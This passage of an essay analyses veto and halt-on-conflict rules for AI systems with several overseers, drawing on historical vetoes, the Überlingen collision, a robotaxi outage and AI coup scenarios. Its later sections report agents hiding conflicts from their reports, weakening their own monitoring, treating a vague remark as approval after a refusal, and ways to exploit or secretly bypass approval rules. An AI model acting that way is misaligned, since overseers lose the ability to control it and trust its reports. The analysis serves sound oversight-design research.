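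The number of members who can block matters less in these cases than it would if objections were random. The Security Council has only five, and they block often, while the WTO had well over a hundred for two decades before any of them shut down its court. What a blocker stands to gain if the decision fails seems to matter more. By blocking, New York kept its port revenue and the United States escaped judges it distrusted, whereas an officer gains nothing by refusing to turn a key.

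The burden of using a veto might explain some of the difference between good and bad uses. A veto that carries no burden attracts objections that matter little to the objector. But a heavy burden deters honest objectors too, and weak ones first. The reforms that the eleven EU governments want, such as early notice and a ban on unrelated demands, look better than a fine because they burden opportunists more than people with a real complaint.

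A veto's scope can be hard to judge, and the useful measure is how much depends on the action it blocks. Appointing judges is a narrow matter, yet blocking appointments disabled the whole system of appeals. At the dam, a veto over "software updates" might sound modest, but it could take the AI offline if the AI needed a security patch to keep running.

The ways around a veto differ mainly in how they treat the party that objected. Uniting for Peace and the WTO's arbitration left the objector free to ignore the result, and they have caused relatively little bitterness. They have also achieved less, because Russia and the United States ignored the results. The assembly's removal of Octavius and the EU's use of Article 122 overrode the objector and achieved their aim, but in both cases the losers could say that the winners had broken the rules. Neither Rome nor the EU had agreed beforehand on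 a procedure for that kind of deadlock. Six cases are too few to establish a general law, but they suggest that people who face a harmful veto and have no lawful way around it will often resort to an unlawful one.

### The disasters that never happened

Most of these stories make vetoes look bad, partly because the harms vetoes cause are easier to document than the harms they prevent. A blocked tax leaves behind letters, speeches and unpaid soldiers, but if a veto prevents a war, there is at most an argument about whether the war would have happened.

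In October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface near Cuba. One officer aboard later recalled that the captain ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and that another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. The story became widely known only in 2002, and historians still disagree about how close the captain came to firing and whether he needed Arkhipov's consent. Since even this famous refusal is so uncertain, there are probably others that nobody has heard of.

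Rare disasters also make it hard to compare institutions by their results. Suppose one institution has a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and another has a veto that removes this risk. The institution without the veto has about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years (0.99¹⁰) and a 74% chance of avoiding it for thirty. Meanwhile, the one with the veto accumulates decades of visible delays, so an observer would probably conclude that the veto did only harm.

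The evidence is also biased in the opposite direction. Governments often don't propose measures they expect someone to veto, so records of vetoes miss good measures as well as bad ones. People also tend to demand vetoes where they already distrust one another. If institutions with vetoes then perform badly, that distrust may be the cause, and they might have broken up sooner under majority rule.

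So the history is better evidence about how vetoes work than about whether their benefits outweigh their harms. Historians can document that New York held out for control of its collectors, or that an expiry date gave Hungary leverage, but not how many rash actions the Security Council's members never attempted because they expected a veto.

### From states to a machine

The lessons about blockers carry over best to AI systems, because the blockers would still be people and organisations. A utility that profits from a full lake has much the same incentive to object as a state with a busy port, whether its objection stops a clerk or an AI. The lesson that the default matters carries over for the same reason.

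The argument for the Security Council's veto applies less well to AI because it depends on great powers being able to leave or fight. Some overseers of an AI have comparable power, such as a company that owns the computers or a government that can ban the system. The dam's regulator has no such power, so its veto has to be justified by the need to protect the fish and by the law. If an AI's designers gave vetoes only to overseers who could leave, they would protect the strongest parties rather than those who most need protection.

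The biggest difference is that engineers can copy an AI and test it, whereas nobody can rerun the 1780s with a different amendment rule. The dam's operators could run copies of the AI through 10,000 simulated storms, with and without a three-key rule. A disaster with a 1% chance per storm, which might take a century to happen in real life, would occur about 100 times. That would remove much of the selection bias. However, the simulation would include only the storms and quarrels its designers had thought of, and they would learn little from it about how the real overseers would bargain once they knew the rule.

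Copying an AI model also copies its mistakes. Rome's ten tribunes were different people, so a faction that had won over one still had to deal with the others. If a thousand dams run the same model, they all share any flaw in how it recognises a valid objection. Vetoes blocked seven Security Council texts in 22 months, while an AI that serves many users might face seven conflicts in an hour. A procedure that requires all the overseers to meet would suit only the most serious conflicts.

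Auditors could examine an AI's records more closely than historians can examine Octavius's motives. They could list every action that an objection stopped, see how things turned out, and estimate how many of the objections helped. They would need records that the AI doesn't write itself, because agents in the ClashBench tests that had disabled another task often didn't mention this in their final reports.

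Developers can also change an AI's rule in an afternoon, whereas the UN Charter can't be amended unless all five permanent members ratify the change. That makes mistakes easier to fix, but it shifts the dispute to who may change the rule. If the developer can change it alone, the overseers keep their vetoes only as long as the developer allows. If every overseer has to agree, the rule becomes as hard to amend as the Articles of Confederation. The overseers could instead adopt the rule for two years at a time and agree at the outset on what replaces it if they don't renew it.

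## How could a rule of stopping on conflict be exploited or secretly bypassed?

If an AI halts whenever its overseers disagree, each overseer can demand something in return for its consent, and anyone who steals one overseer's account can stop the AI. People who need the work done then have a reason to get around the rule, and training may encourage the AI to do the same.

### The price of consent

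Suppose a repair to the dam's gates is worth 100 to the flood agency and the regulator together, and objecting would use up staff time and goodwill worth 5 to the utility. If the repair needs everyone's consent, the utility can demand money or support in another dispute worth up to 100, even if it has nothing against the repair, because the other two would rather give up 99 than go without it. Under majority rule, the other two can approve the repair without the utility, so they have no reason to give it anything for its consent.

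In a one-off dispute, the others might refuse to pay and expect the utility to back down, since objecting would then lose it 5 and gain it nothing. But these overseers will share the dam for decades, and the utility can teach the others to pay by objecting occasionally, even at a loss. The others also can't easily tell a bluff from a real grievance. If the repair would cost the utility 30 in lost water, a demand for 30 is fair compensation and a demand for 90 is mostly extortion, but the AI receives the same objection and stops in both cases.

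Two holdouts can block a project that everyone could have gained from. If the repair is worth 100 to the flood agency and nothing to anyone else, and the utility and the regulator each demand 60 to agree to it, the agency would have to pay 120, so it gives up.

People hold out more when they have a veto. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2013) had 48 participants in Oxford divide £20 in groups of three, with the pot shrinking by a tenth after each failed round. In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of that gap exists because unanimity requires three yes votes instead of two, but individuals also refused more often. When offered about what they could expect from waiting, roughly 30% of the pot, they refused 48% of the time under majority rule and 64% under unanimity. Refusing is risky under majority rule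 because the next proposer can leave you out.

In the last ten of the fifteen periods, more than three-quarters of proposals under majority rule gave one person nothing, while almost every proposal under unanimity gave everyone at least 30%. A follow-up by Miller and Vanberg (2014), *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals fail more often in larger groups under either rule, and that unanimity causes extra delay in both small and large groups.

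A record of who blocked a decision can mislead readers about who was unreasonable. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each told to get the most points for its own group. One representative asked for a plan, another made the only offer, and any "no" vote left all three groups with a fallback. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second voted no. The vote alone makes the second representative look like the obstacle, but it had asked for a plan that would have helped all three groups. In all 60 games of the final experiment, the representative who stood to lose had made such a request.

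In an earlier set of games, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, each at some group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone. Majority rule therefore takes leverage away from honest objectors as well as extortionists. Each game had a single final offer, so voters had no chance to hold out for more. This makes the games better evidence about protecting groups from harmful offers than about extortion.

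### One stolen account

If one overseer's objection is enough to halt the AI, an outside attacker can halt it by taking over a single overseer's account. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of controlling any given account, independently of the others. With *n* accounts, the attacker has a 1 − 0.98*ⁿ* chance of being able to force a halt. Forging unanimous approval requires controlling every account, which has probability 0.02*ⁿ*.

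| Rule | Chance of forcing a stop | Chance of forging approval |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides alone | 2% | 2% |
| Two of three must approve | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All three must approve | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| All ten must approve | 18.3% | Practically zero |

A halt rule therefore makes forged approvals very rare but forced stops fairly common, and each added overseer makes stops easier to force. On these figures, requiring all three overseers to agree is safer than requiring two only if a forged action does more than 49 times as much harm as a forced stop. As with honest mistakes, that is more plausible when the action is removing a safety limit than when it is lowering the lake before a storm.

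The 0.0008% chance of a forged approval holds only if the accounts fail separately. If all three overseers log in through one company's system, and an attacker has a 0.5% chance of breaking into it, the chance of a forged approval rises to at least 0.5%, more than 600 times higher. The 5.9% chance of a forced halt may also be too low. If the AI treats silence as a refusal, an attacker can stop it by cutting off an overseer's phone and internet. Attackers can also time the halt for Thursday night, when it could flood a town, rather than Monday, when it would only be a nuisance.

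An advantage of forced stops is that the victim usually finds out. The utility can disown an objection it never made and the work resumes, whereas water that has already gone down the river can't be recovered.

### Why people add a hidden tie-breaker

Deadlock makes people want to remove the check that caused it, sometimes even when the check is helping them. Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2023), in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?*, had 243 participants in Uruguay choose between two rules. Under the first, two simulated decision-makers had to agree to a change. Under the second, one of them decided alone and the participant paid a charge. Without a deadlock, participants chose the second rule about 10% of the time. A deadlock raised that share by 31 percentage points when the blocked change was probably beneficial, which is reasonable. But the share also rose by 19 points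 when the change had only a 20% chance of being beneficial, and by 10 points when the decision-maker who refused was known to be unbiased, so the refusal proved the change was harmful.

The 19-point result is less certain than the others because it lost statistical significance under a stricter analysis. Forteza and colleagues also asked participants before each choice whether there was a deadlock, which may have drawn their attention to it. The experiment supports the idea that people under a veto want a way out, but because participants chose openly, it can't show how often people take one in secret.

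At the dam, staff in the utility's control room might be given an override code for maintenance and start using it for disputed releases. Managers might decide that a change of less than 2 million cubic metres is routine and needs no consent, so anyone who wants to lower the lake by 10 million could order six routine changes. Operators might also move disputed work to an older control program that only the utility controls. Each step has an innocent explanation, but together they would allow disputed changes without the consent that the three-key rule still formally requires.

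Loosening a rule can be legitimate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends relaxing approval requirements once an agent has demonstrated that it is reliable. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a theoretical paper, accepts that unanimity may be too slow or impossible, but argues that a group that settles for less should admit that it is binding some members without their consent. A tie-breaker is hidden when some overseers don't know of it or never accepted it. This is worse than having no veto, because a regulator who wrongly believes it has a veto probably won't take precautions it might take if it knew it could be outvoted, such as stationing an inspector at the gates.

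### Tie-breakers that nobody chose

Language models also contain tie-breakers that nobody put there on purpose. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models two opposing roles of equal authority, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser, with no rule for choosing between them. The models raised the conflict in 96% of answers when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but in half of answers when given an ordinary task, such as advising someone whether to bet a day's income on a horse race.

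The models almost never halted, refusing in only 2% of answers. In 45%, they followed one role and dropped the other. Of the answers that looked like compromises, 35% leaned to one side. When a model represented both a buyer and a seller, 62% of its compromises favoured the buyer. An overseer might not notice the lean because such an answer would sound balanced.

Which of two conflicting instructions a model follows can depend on where they appear. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 openly available models instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as different ways of capitalising the same data field, and varied only how the instructions arrived. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model. When the instructions came in separate messages,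 the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. A keyword count found that the models flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.9% of replies.

If a program at the dam combined the day's orders into one message in alphabetical order, the flood agency's order would come first and tend to prevail over those of the regulator and the utility. If the program sent the orders separately, the last one might prevail instead. Changing the model could also change the outcome. In most conflicts, Alibaba's Qwen models didn't follow an operator's policy given at the start of the conversation, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually did when they acted at all. Whoever formats the messages has some control over the AI's decisions, possibly without knowing it.

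Order made little difference in the tests by Lee and colleagues, perhaps because a model can blend two roles but can't capitalise a word in two ways. Neither study used the strongest current models or involved real overseers with something to lose. In both studies, though, the models usually settled a conflict between equal instructions without halting.

### Asking whoever will say yes

An AI that has to get approval could also learn to choose whom it asks. If it asks the dam's overseers one by one and acts on the first yes, it needs only one approval, even though the rule requires all three. At the earlier error rates, this raises the share of bad actions that get through from 0.1% to 27.1%, and rewording the request after each refusal would raise it further.

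Training could unintentionally encourage an AI to hide conflicts. Suppose an AI in training scores 1 for finishing a task, 0 for halting, and −4 if graders catch it hiding a conflict. If graders catch a fraction *p* of hidden conflicts, hiding one scores 1 − 5*p* on average, which is better than halting if they catch less than a fifth of them. The AI wouldn't need to understand these incentives, since training reinforces whatever scores well.

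There is good evidence that agents leave conflicts out of their reports. In ClashBench, they did so in nearly a third of successful takeovers. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work. OpenAI also says it has worked to reduce one model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission when pursuing a user's goal.

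The closest documented case to shopping among overseers comes from a university lab. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes how one of the lab's AI agents recommended installing a software tool. A second agent, which reviewed the first one's work, objected, and the head of the lab agreed to hold off. The reviewing agent told the first to stand down, and the first acknowledged the message. Six hours later, the head of the lab shared an article about the same tool and asked for insights. The first agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem. The head of the lab replied with a remark that meant roughly "keep talking", and the agent treated it as approval and began the installation.

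The agent received a clear refusal through one channel but acted on an ambiguous word from another. It hadn't sought out a more lenient overseer, though, since the head of the lab had started the conversation. It also had conflicting instructions to ask when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking. Nobody seems to have shown that training teaches agents to seek out lenient overseers.

Agents can respect a plain refusal. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes 100 pairs of retail tasks in which a person either approved or rejected a proposed action. None of the three models tested carried out a rejected action, so each model's true rate of doing so is probably below 3.7%, and they completed 96% to 100% of the approved ones. But each run had only one clear answer. The lab's agent went wrong when a vaguer remark followed an earlier refusal, which is closer to what several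 overseers would produce.

### An arbiter can be captured too

Arbitration can also be exploited. If the AI obeys whichever overseer ranks highest, an attacker needs only that overseer's account. Using the earlier figures, the attacker would have a 2% chance of forging an approval, 2,500 times the chance under a rule that requires all three overseers to approve. If the AI uses its own judgement, an overseer can influence it with a slanted forecast or a well-placed instruction.

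Voting doesn't solve this, because whoever drafts the proposals has great power. Suppose the overseers divide 100 hours of control over the gates by majority vote. The utility starts with 34 hours, the flood agency and the regulator start with 33 each, and the utility drafts every proposal. It first proposes 66 hours for itself, 34 for the agency and none for the regulator. The agency votes yes because it gains an hour. The utility then proposes 99 for itself, none for the agency and 1 for the regulator, which votes yes for the same reason.

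*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, whoever sets the agenda gets almost exactly what they want if nobody has a veto and there are enough rounds. This holds even when voters look ahead, as a flood agency might by refusing the first offer. Three rounds are enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. A veto is one of the few things that limit this power, including when the AI drafts the proposals.

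Someone who gains from inaction, such as a utility that wants a full lake, can exploit a halt rule. Foreign courts used the old Polish veto in a similar way by bribing deputies. An arbiter is a better target for someone who wants a particular action. A captured arbiter is also harder to notice, because the gates keep moving as normal, whereas a halt makes people ask who objected.

### Reasons, costs and audits

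The mildest remedy for abuse of a veto is to require a reason for each objection. The objector could be required to name the interest at stake and propose a version of the action it would accept. The second requirement is probably more useful. In Ali's final games, putting the objector's own request to a vote would have offered everyone a gain in all 60 cases, although Ali didn't test this rule. Ali did test showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, which raised the number of agreements that helped everyone from 6 to 31 out of 60. The dam's AI could similarly list how much better or worse off each option would leave each overseer than doing nothing.

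Reasons are easy to invent, however, and overseers may let their own AI agents write them. *Trilemma* (2026) describes agents whose users' private preferences clashed with confidentiality and honesty. Some gave misleading justifications and others declined to explain themselves. Having the AI or an official decide which reasons are good enough would be arbitration again. It seems better to let any objection stand temporarily but show the stated reason to every overseer, so that overseers who often give weak excuses become known for it.

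Charging for objections is riskier. In the earlier example of a repair worth 100, a fee of 40 per objection would deter an overseer facing a genuine loss of 30, but not one who hopes to extract 90 by objecting. A fee that rises with each objection is better aimed at repeated blocking, but it also penalises a flood agency that objects often because the year is wet. It wouldn't deter an attacker with a stolen account either, since the real owner pays. Giving more weight to overseers with more at stake can also be exploited, because they can exaggerate their stakes. *The Axiom of Consent* suggests that such claims may need verification or caps.

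Audits don't burden honest objectors, and they are the only one of these remedies that deals with hidden tie-breakers. Syed and colleagues suggest research on systems that reveal conflicts to a higher authority, but some checks are possible now. The simplest is to show the AI its orders and ask whether they were compatible, since models that kept quiet about a conflict during a task nearly always raised it when asked directly. Auditors could also replay a decision with the orders in a different sequence. If the AI follows the regulator only when the regulator's order comes first, the sequence is the tie-breaker. Finally, auditors could plant conflicts and count how many the AI reports, which would show whether it benefits from hiding them.

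An audit has to go deeper than a routine review. In the lab described by Cuadros and Maiga, the reviewing agent found one unauthorised software package the next day, but nobody found the other 107 unauthorised components until an investigation days later. Cuadros and Maiga recommend that software enforce a refusal until someone formally lifts it, instead of leaving it as a message the agent may later discount. That would also make shopping among overseers much harder, because a second overseer's casual approval couldn't override the first one's refusal.

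In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track, investigate and disclose unwanted behaviour by its models, and came with six reports. A similar scheme for the dam would have to cover what people do as well as what the AI does, because testing the model won't reveal an override code or a new definition of "routine". The licence could require the operator to notify all three overseers whenever anyone changes who can approve an action, what counts as a conflict, or which system does the work.

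## When does stopping do harm or take a side?

A halt can do harm even if nobody abuses it. Events continue while an AI waits for its overseers to agree, and one overseer may like where they are heading. The harm is easiest to see in machines that move. Disputes over who is in charge show how hard it is to stop without helping one side.

### Opposite orders above Lake Constance

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 carrying cargo and a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also had TCAS, a system that detects nearby traffic and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely.

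The official German account, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, cockpit recordings, radio traffic and radar:

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew began to descend; TCAS told them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
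| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb; the captain replied that the controller was "guiding us down" |
| 29 | The controller repeated the order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledged it |
| 22 | TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported to Zurich that they were descending because of TCAS |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
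| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board died.

The Tupolev's crew was in much the same position as an AI with two overseers, and it wavered. Thirty seconds before the collision, the pilot at the controls pulled back, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated the order, and the pilot pushed the nose down again. The copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out TCAS's instruction twice.

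The BFU found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against TCAS's instruction. The deeper causes it found were that the company running air traffic control in Zurich had for years let one controller work alone on quiet nights while the other rested, and that the regulations on TCAS were "incomplete and partially contradictory". Ambiguous wording from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret the procedure differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. MiGFlug's aviation blog post *Überlingen* adds that the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control. A pilot could reasonably take that to mean that the controller came first.

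An aircraft can't stop in the air, so the nearest thing to a halt would have been to hold height. If both crews had held height until the controller and TCAS agreed, the aircraft would have stayed level with each other on crossing courses. If only the Tupolev's crew had held height, the Boeing would probably have passed several hundred feet below, because its crew was descending. So one party's halt can be safe because another party is acting, but the Tupolev's crew couldn't be sure what the Boeing was doing.

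Even "no change" was ambiguous. Seven seconds after the controller ordered the Tupolev's crew to descend, TCAS told them to climb. They had already begun to descend, so carrying on as before meant obeying the controller.

In November 2003, MiGFlug reports, ICAO changed its rules so that a TCAS instruction to climb or descend takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Japan had asked for this change eleven days after the collision, in its report on a 2001 near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft. The rule is a fixed form of arbitration, and there were good reasons to rank TCAS first. TCAS gave both crews coordinated instructions in the same second, while the controller gave an order to only one crew. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the other traffic was on their right when the Boeing was on their left.

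But which source came first probably mattered less than whether both crews used the same ranking. The planes collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. If both had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had obeyed only the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed at 36,000 feet, and they would probably have missed each other, though by less than the regulations required.

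### The cars that waited for an answer

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo was running about 1,000 driverless taxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped before intersections with their hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

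The cars stopped in this case to request permission, not because their overseers disagreed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally requests a confirmation check before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo reports the number of successful crossings but not the number of stoppages, so it's hard to tell how often the procedure failed.

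A queue of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute, and the cars normally send 5. If an outage raises that to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes. A team large enough for unrelated problems can be far too small when one event causes them all at once. A river commissioner who settles disputes at dams would face the same difficulty, because a storm that sets the overseers of one dam against each other will probably do the same at every dam on the river.

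Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. That is hard if the operator treats each car as independent. A stop that is reasonable for one car can be bad for the street if hundreds of cars do the same. Axios warns that in an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency responders.

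When Waymo suspended the service that evening, it directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, so stopping the fleet safely took a good deal more driving. Afterwards it began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when the fleet was small. They had worked in smaller outages, but the same procedure isn't necessarily cautious for a thousand cars.

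### Which systems are safe when stopped?

Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it goes into a harmless state when it stops working, and *fail-operational* if it has to keep working through a fault because no such state is available. A lift that clamps to its rails when the cable breaks is fail-safe. An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational, so they have backups.

The same distinction applies to an AI that stops on purpose, but it often depends as much on when the AI stops as on what it controls. A driverless car is safe when stopped at the kerb but dangerous when stopped in an intersection. The dam is safe to leave alone on Monday but may not be by Thursday. Office work is mostly safe to stop, but an AI that stops halfway through moving customer records between databases may leave some records in both and others in neither.

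It helps to compare how long the system can wait before somebody gets hurt with how long the overseers need to agree. If a bank's compliance and sales departments disagree about a transfer, a day's delay usually does little harm and is often long enough to settle the matter. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds from the moment the orders clashed. An AI's designers can estimate both times in advance, but the overseers will probably underestimate how long they need to agree, because the disputes that stop an AI are the ones they didn't expect.

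### Leaving the gates alone

If the AI leaves the dam's gates as they are on Monday evening, the lake stays at about 90 million cubic metres until the storm comes. This satisfies the utility, which wants at least 88 million. It also satisfies the regulator for now, though water pouring over the spillway on Thursday night may still wash away the eggs. For three days, halting has the same physical effect as deciding to ignore the flood agency.

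The halt also makes the flood agency's request harder to meet. On Monday evening the AI could bring the lake down to 80 million in time by releasing about 39 cubic metres a second. If the overseers argue for a day, the required rate rises to 58, and after two days it's 116. If the gates can release at most 100, the AI would have to open them fully about 28 hours before the deadline, and after Wednesday afternoon no agreement could give the flood agency what it wanted. The utility could therefore block the request just by prolonging the argument until then.

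The AI could reduce this bias by identifying which part of the action the overseers dispute. Lowering the lake from 90 to 88 million cubic metres doesn't break the utility's order, and it takes about 28 hours at 20 cubic metres a second, a rate the regulator allows. The flood agency wants that release and nobody has forbidden it, so an AI that freezes the gates entirely withholds it for no reason. The remaining 8 million cubic metres are still in dispute, and halting their release still favours the utility.

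A freeze also favours whoever acted just before the conflict began. If the flood agency had got the gates open on Sunday, releasing 39 cubic metres a second, a freeze on Monday would have kept the water flowing, and the utility would have been the one demanding a decision. The controller at Überlingen had a similar advantage, having given an instruction seven seconds before TCAS issued its own. Overseers who know that the AI will freeze things as they stand have a reason to change them first. People can write a different default into the licence, as some countries do for late budgets, but any default will favour someone.

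### A general who orders a coup

The dam's overseers agree on who the overseers are, but in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, the difficulty is often whose orders should count. Davidson imagines General Rennick, who commands a corps of armoured vehicles, drones and robots through an AI that can direct every machine without human involvement. Rennick tells the AI that foreign intelligence has compromised the civilian government, and orders it to send the corps to Washington to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, to jam Congress's communications, and to disperse the crowds gathering to protest.

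If the AI halts during a coup, the government gets nearly everything it needs, because it only needs the machines to stay where they are, while the coup needs them to move. Human forces have often provided a similar protection. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson notes that people who declare a coup have historically run the risk that the rest of the state and society won't go along with it. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that no single illegal order can cause a catastrophe today because armies ask officers and soldiers to use their own judgement in very narrow circumstances. Replacing those people with obedient machines would remove this protection, and an AI that halts would restore part of it.

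Halting protects the government only if the plotters still need the AI to do something. Suppose Rennick's human troops already hold the Capitol, the president orders the AI to retake it, and Rennick orders the AI to stand down. If the AI halts, Rennick keeps the building. In both versions of the case, halting helps whoever is already in control.

### Law as the tie-breaker

The obvious answer to Rennick is that a coup is illegal. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to be loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for anyone, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would obey any order, and argue that a government staffed largely by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people, some of whom would refuse illegal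 orders.

Older proposals of this kind usually relied on programmers to translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current AI systems can read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability. Future agents should be able to find the relevant laws, keep up with changes, and consult lawyers in hard cases. The law would impose duties directly on the agents, including those in the core parts of constitutional and criminal law. People could still sue those behind an agent, but O'Keefe and colleagues consider this a weak safeguard in government, where immunity often protects officials and the state.

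For an AI with several overseers, this would settle some conflicts by removing the illegal orders. It would stop Rennick's plain coup without requiring the AI to decide whether foreign agents have really compromised the government. It wouldn't help at the dam, because the law allows all three bodies to give the orders they gave.

It also requires somebody to determine what the law is, which is the problem in Davidson's next scenario. Rennick gives the same order, but now with a memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel, a Justice Department office whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. The AI can confirm that the memorandum is genuine. According to the memorandum, the Insurrection Act, which allows the president to use troops inside the country in some emergencies, permits the operation. The AI finds the reasoning unsound and has no other evidence that anyone has invoked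 the Act. It doesn't know that the office's new head is an associate of Rennick's.

Consulting lawyers doesn't help here, because the official lawyers wrote the memorandum. If the AI accepts it, anyone who gains control of one small office can control the corps. If the AI rejects it, it puts its own reading of the law above that of the body responsible for interpreting it. That might be the right decision in this case, but as a general policy it would give the AI the final say on what the law means, with no appeal.

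A halt avoids declaring the memorandum wrong, but Rennick doesn't get the corps either way. It would also give the AI time to ask for something easier to check than legal reasoning. The Insurrection Act gives the power to the president, who has to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse, so the AI could reasonably ask to see it. A proclamation would give the AI confirmation from a second source, and the lack of one would be a much simpler reason to refuse than its opinion of a legal argument.

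But a rule of halting whenever the law is in doubt can also help Rennick. His associate could write a memorandum concluding that the army can't lawfully *defend* the Capitol. If the AI halts because it can't be sure, the loyal machines stay in their barracks while the plotters walk in. Such a memorandum is fairly easy to write, since it only has to leave the question open, not persuade the AI that the plotters are right.

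Defenders of civilian control have another objection to an AI that decides for itself. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026), in *Who Checks the President?*, argue that checking contentious policies is the job of elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public, not the military. If that's right about human officers, it presumably applies at least as strongly to their software. But the argument is about contentious policies, and an officer who accepts it still has to tell a contentious order from an illegal one.

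Even an AI that interpreted the law perfectly might cause serious harm by following it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that many legal rules rely on distinctively human characteristics, and doubts that obeying existing law would make AI agents behave well in general. Powerful actors such as corporations and governments also influence the laws meant to control them. In Davidson's example, the US military has fully automated its forces, but thousands of officers each command a different part. An AI receives a valid order to merge control of every part into one terminal, from which a single person, or a thief, could direct the entire force. Everything in the example is lawful, so a law-following AI would have no reason to refuse.

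An AI that halts only when its overseers conflict wouldn't refuse either, because nobody in the chain of command has objected. A halt would protect people here only if somebody outside that chain, such as a legislature, had the right to object. Torges describes comparable checks on nuclear forces, which require more than one party to commit the force or let subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as legality. Commanders typically have to agree to these checks before anyone can introduce them, and they often resist because the checks constrain them. They object less to passwords and hardened communications, which protect their own control.

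### When the chain of command is too slow

Davidson's hard cases also include a chain of command that is slow or unclear. In these cases the AI may be willing to defer to people, but the arrangements for doing so have broken down.

Suppose an AI runs a city's air defences and needs a colonel's approval to fire. Its radar shows a missile that will land in four minutes, but the headquarters takes ten minutes to reply. If the AI halts until it hears from the colonel, it in effect decides not to defend the city, which benefits the attacker. Suppose instead that a drone has orders to strike a convoy at noon. The headquarters learns that the convoy is carrying aid and sends a recall, but jamming blocks the signal. If the drone is designed to halt when it loses contact, the convoy is saved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists lost contact among the risks that a defence organisation must address,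 since a system without a link can't receive a recall or a change of orders.

Neither example considers that the enemy may know the rule. If a force stops whenever it loses contact, the enemy can stop it by jamming the radio, which is usually easier than fighting it. But if the force carries on without contact, nobody can correct it. The problem grows as machines get faster. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI could pick military targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

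Armies have long dealt with slow orders by telling subordinates what the commander is trying to achieve and letting them act within that aim. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls the right balance "disciplined initiative" and asks whether a machine could have it. In people, it depends on training, team cohesion, a common culture and trust. The difficulty is developing a machine that responds to the same influences and verifying that it does. Until someone does both, an AI that acts on its reading of what the commander would have wanted is arbitrating, and the commander may only find out afterwards.

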